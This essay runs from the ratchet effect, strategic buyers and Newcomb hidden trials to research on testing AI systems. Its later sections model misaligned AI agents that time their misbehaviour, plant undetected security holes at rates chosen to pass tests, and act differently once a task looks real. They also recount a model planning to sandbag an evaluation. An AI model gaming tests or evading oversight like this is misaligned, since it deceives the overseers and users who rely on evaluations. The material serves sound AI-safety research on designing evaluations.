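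In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985), the planner cannot promise to ignore what the first period reveals. An earlier version (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) sets out the simplest case, in which a factory is either productive or unproductive, only its managers know which, and the planner sets its pay twice. The planner pays just enough to keep an unproductive factory running. A productive factory profits on the same terms, and it profits more as the planner becomes more convinced that it is unproductive.

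The planner can still persuade productive factories to reveal that they are productive, but may have to pay a bigger bonus per unit in the first period than would make sense without a second. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, reached a more pessimistic result for an employer who doesn't know a worker's ability. Whatever pay scheme the employer offers in the first period, some workers of different ability will behave alike.

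### A buyer who refuses a bargain

Suppose a buyer values a good at $10. The seller, who doesn't know this, offers the good for $6 today and will offer it again tomorrow. If the buyer accepts today, the seller concludes that she values it highly and raises tomorrow's price to $10. If she refuses, the seller lowers the price to $2.

| | Buyer gains today | Buyer gains tomorrow | Buyer's total | Seller's revenue |
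|---|---|---|---|---|
| She buys today | $4 | $0, at a price of $10 | $4 | $16 at most |
| She refuses today | $0 | $8, at a price of $2 | $8 | $2 |
| The price stays at $6 whatever she does | $4 | $4 | $8 | $12 |

She should refuse. The seller then wrongly infers that the good is worth less than $6 to her. Someone who valued it at $5 would refuse too, so the refusal doesn't distinguish the two buyers. Under this pricing rule, everyone who values the good at less than $14 refuses, so the seller can correctly infer only that her value is below $14.

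In the last row, the seller fixes the price instead of trying to learn about the buyer. He earns $10 more, and she does just as well as she did by misleading him. But she has to believe that he will keep the price fixed after seeing her buy. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, studied long relationships between buyers and sellers, where trade gradually reveals what the buyer would pay and the seller may be unable to promise not to use that information. They also considered long-term contracts that the two sides could later renegotiate.

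The buyer's answer also depends on how much she cares about tomorrow. If she values a dollar tomorrow at less than 50 cents today, she prefers the $4 bargain today to the $8 one tomorrow, so she buys.

### Learning from a buyer who knows the method

In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) extended this problem to thousands of rounds. They had online advertising in mind, where the same advertiser may bid for space on web pages all day, often with no rival bidder. In each round the seller sets a price between 0 and 1, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Her value for the space comes from a fixed distribution that only she knows. The seller announces the pricing algorithm in advance, and the buyer picks the plan that earns her the most against it.

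Standard learning algorithms do badly here, even though they still guarantee the seller nearly as much revenue as the best fixed price would have earned, given how the buyer actually behaved. If the buyer refuses every price above one cent, one cent is the best price in hindsight, and a better learning algorithm finds it sooner. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer, and call the shortfall strategic regret.

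One algorithm works in phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, the seller first tries every price on a list for a set number of rounds, then charges whichever price earned most for the rest of the phase. Nothing the buyer does in this second part affects later prices, so she answers honestly. In the first part, a lie can lower the price she pays afterwards, but she loses every bargain she turns down. A longer first part gives the seller better estimates and makes a lying buyer give up more bargains.

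Whether that is enough depends on the buyer's patience. Amin and colleagues add up the weights she gives to all the rounds and call the total her horizon. If she gives each round 90% of the weight of the one before, her horizon never exceeds 10 rounds, however many she plays. Their simplest algorithm starts at the top price and lowers it slightly after each refusal. If this buyer always values the space at the top price, then by their formula the seller loses at most about 4% of the honest revenue over a million rounds, and at most 40% over 10,000 rounds.

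If the buyer is as patient as the seller, no algorithm can guarantee that the seller's average loss per round shrinks toward zero. Amin and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, some buyer makes the seller lose at least a twelfth of the buyer's horizon, which is the whole game when the buyer does not discount future rounds.

The difficulty starts when the tester uses the answers. A seller who names prices at random gets honest answers, because the answers don't affect the prices, and soon knows the buyer's values well. Once the seller starts setting prices based on those answers, a patient buyer has a reason to answer dishonestly. An impatient buyer won't give up many bargains now to get lower prices later.

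### What a two-boxer has to hide

Hidden trials also use early behaviour to set later terms, but the incentives differ in some important ways:

| Who is being tested | False impression | Cost of keeping it up | When to drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A productive factory | It is unproductive | Bonuses it could have earned | When no later target depends on its output |
| A buyer with a high value | She values the good little | Bargains she refuses | In the last round |
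| A player who would take both boxes from Omega | She is a habitual one-boxer | Nothing in a trial, $1,000 in the real game | When the game is almost certainly real |

Only the two-boxer gains by creating a false impression. A player who would one-box anyway has nothing to hide.

The buyer loses bargains whenever she misleads the seller, so a patient seller can catch an impatient buyer. A trial game pays nothing, so a two-boxer who knows she is in one can pose as a one-boxer for free. Impatience won't expose her either, since a session lasts a few minutes and all the money comes at the end. Disguising the trials as real games gives her something to lose, as the buyer has, because any departure from her true preference costs her $1,000 if the game happens to be real. At the usual stakes, that cost is trivial compared with the million.

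As Amin and colleagues point out about earlier pricing research, a seller who meets a new buyer in every round doesn't have this problem, because no buyer returns to benefit from a lower price. A predictor could similarly learn from other people's choices. Their answers would be honest, but they would describe people in general rather than the person being tested.

The buyer can drop her act in the last round because she knows which round it is. The player in a hidden-trial game can't tell which game is real, so she poses as a one-boxer in that one too. The buyer's act hides what the good is worth to her, which is what the seller wants to know. The predictor only has to forecast how many boxes the player will take, and it can do that as long as she keeps up her act.

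### Tests that look like the real task

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, separate these two purposes in a model of testing AI systems. An employer, whom economists call the principal, wants to hand a task to an AI agent. The agent may share her aims (aligned) or not (misaligned), and she can't tell which. She can only test it and then give it the task or withhold it. She can't punish it or limit what it does. These are the payoffs:

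| | Principal | Aligned agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the task and does it well | G | G | −1 |
| The agent gets the task and does it badly | −1 | −1 | R |
| The agent doesn't get the task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If agents can recognise the tests, both kinds pass and the tests can't tell them apart. Chen and colleagues therefore let the principal make every test identical to the real task and wipe the agent's memory after each test. The agent knows the rules and how many tests there are, but not where it is in the sequence, so it has to choose one probability of acting well and use it every time.

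Suppose the principal gives it the task only if it acts well in all N tests. An aligned agent always does. A misaligned agent that acts well with probability p expects

pᴺ × [R − (R + 1)p],

which is the chance of passing times what the task is then worth to it. Its best choice is p = N ÷ (N + 1) × R ÷ (R + 1). For R = 9, this gives:

| Tests | Chance that it acts well each time | Chance that it passes them all |
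|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 100 | 89% | 0.001% |

With more tests, the misaligned agent behaves better because any one task is more likely to be a test. It also has to behave well more times in a row to avoid being caught, and Chen and colleagues prove that this always outweighs its better behaviour on each task. Their "screening effect" is the tests' power to catch misaligned agents, and their "disciplining effect" is the better behaviour of those that pass.

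The tests reveal the agent's preferences because it would rather have no task than do the task well. It can gain only by sometimes acting badly, and it can't save the bad acts for the real task.

The principal may prefer to discipline such an agent. If G is 1, she breaks even on an agent that acts well half the time, and the agent with R = 9 will accept acting well up to 90% of the time. Given enough tests, she can set the pass mark just below 90%. Nearly every agent then passes, and the misaligned ones act well about 90% of the time. This bargain is generally possible when R is greater than 1 ÷ G.

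The principal has to commit to the pass mark, though. An agent that acts well nine times in ten is worth using even if it fails the test, so she would be tempted to use it anyway. Knowing this, the agent would stop making the effort. Screening doesn't need this commitment. Given enough tests, even a principal who decides afresh after each one can do as well as if she used only the aligned agents.

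Chen and colleagues also consider a misaligned agent that would rather do the task well than not get it. A principal who can commit can then make it act well every time, so its record will be identical to an aligned agent's. Rachel is in this position because she would much rather take one box and find the million than take both and leave with $1,000, so well-designed trials don't reveal her as a two-boxer.

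### When the agent remembers

A builder can't wipe a human player's memory between games, so hidden trials are closer to Chen and colleagues' second model, in which the agent remembers everything but doesn't know how many tests there will be.

Suppose the principal draws a number of tests from 0 to 19, each equally likely, and gives the agent the real task next if it has acted well so far. The real task is then equally likely to be in any of 20 positions. Suppose also that R is at most 1 ÷ G, so the principal can hope for nothing better than screening. A misaligned agent doesn't improve its chance of acting badly on the real task by waiting, and it risks having to do that task well. It therefore acts badly at once, and the principal catches it in a test 19 times out of 20.

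To make the agent behave until the last position, she can give that position a high enough chance of holding the real task that the agent prefers to wait for it. One way is to raise the chance steadily from each position to the next. With R = 9, each position must be at least 10/9 as likely as the one before. The agent then behaves until the twentieth position, which can have as little as an 11% chance of holding the real task. The Newcomb player needs far less incentive, because being correctly taken for a one-boxer is nearly as good as fooling the predictor.

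All this depends on the principal's promise to follow her own random draw. An agent that reaches the last possible position knows that the task is real. A misaligned agent will act badly there, so a principal who fears that the agent is misaligned will refuse to hand over the task then. The same reasoning rules out each earlier position in turn, back to the first, as it did for a predictor that reasoned about the player. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, if there is a maximum number of tests, the principal does no better by testing than by relying on her first guess about the agent.

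The hidden-trial program has an advantage here over a person running the same experiment, because players can read its rule and it will follow that rule even when a thoughtful principal would decide not to.

### A thousand clean tests

The same three economists, with Vojtěch Kovařík and Vincent Conitzer, give a more concrete example in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. A company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. Customers will then use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, with the goal of planting security holes.

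If a misaligned assistant planted holes in a fixed 1% of tasks, 1,000 clean tests would lower the odds that it was misaligned to below 1 in 20,000.

But a strategic assistant chooses how often to plant holes. Suppose it can't tell tests from real use, and values doing honest work after release no more than not being released. Its best rate is then about one hole in 1,000 tasks. At that rate it has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it plants about ten holes among the customers' 10,000 tasks. The same clean record now leaves about a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned.

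That result is sensitive to what the assistant wants. Counting a planted hole as 1 and no release as 0, the paper's formula gives:

| Value of honest work to the assistant | Share of tasks in which it plants a hole | Chance of passing 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | About half | Practically none |
| 0 | About 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.001 or more | None | Certain |

In the first row the tests reveal what the assistant prefers, while in the last they control its behaviour completely and reveal nothing about its preferences. A slight preference for honest work is enough to move the assistant from the middle row to the last. On the same scale, where 0 is the $1,000 from taking both boxes when the opaque one is empty and 1 is $1,001,000, correctly predicted one-boxing is worth 0.999. At that value, one trial is enough to make a player one-box if she can't distinguish it from the real game.

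The company must also be able to recognize a hole. If the assistant can plant holes that no test detects, it can plant them as often as it likes and still pass. A predictor of Newcomb choices doesn't have this problem, because anyone can see how many boxes the person took.

### A sign that the task is real

Few tests match real conditions perfectly, and the differences can let a subject behave differently when tested. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, software in diesel cars detected official tests and switched to a low-emission mode during them. This behavior can also arise without anyone planning it. Researchers breeding digital organisms wanted to keep replication rates low and checked the rates in particular episodes, but the organisms evolved to replicate fast at all other times.

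Kovařík's group considers an agent that usually can't tell whether it is being tested but sometimes sees an unmistakable sign. It matters a great deal whether the signs appear in tests or in real tasks. Suppose nothing ever gives a test away, but one real task in a hundred contains something that could never occur in a test. The coding assistant can then behave perfectly except when it sees such a sign. It passes every test, however many are run, and plants about 100 holes in 10,000 uses instead of ten.

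An agent that recognises most tests by signs that give them away may assume that any task without those signs is real, and misbehave there. The company can still catch it if a few of the tests also lack the signs.

Chen and colleagues' result on partial information fits this pattern. Given enough tests, their principal can still screen out misaligned agents if every clue the agent might see in the real task also has a reasonable chance of appearing in each test. This holds even if the clues are strong and the agent uses them to guess what it did in earlier tests.

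The worst mistake a builder of hidden trials could make is to let something appear only in the real game. The commenter's program contains a line announcing the actual game, which would have been such a mistake if the commenter had not disabled it. A builder could avoid this by showing the announcement in some trials too, but that would mean lying to the players.

### AI systems that recognise tests

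By mid-2025, AI language models could sometimes detect that they were being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* cites benchmarks of how well models understand their own situation, where scores were well above zero but not particularly impressive. It also cites individual cases in which models in commercial use correctly recognised a test, and one in which a model identified the test's purpose.

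In one test, the model Claude 3.7 was given documentation according to which a high score in biology would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, the model planned to give some wrong answers to stay under the 50% threshold. It then reconsidered, concluded that the question was probably a test of its ethics, and submitted correct answers. These answers are weak evidence of what it would have done if it had believed the threat was real.

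These cases show that models sometimes recognise tests and that this can change their answers, but not how often it happens. According to the paper, this ability was likely to improve steadily, like other capabilities, so figures from early 2025 probably understate what later models can do. Developers also train models on a large share of the internet, so a model may have seen a published test before taking it, or may recognise it from what people have written about it, especially if the test is widely used.
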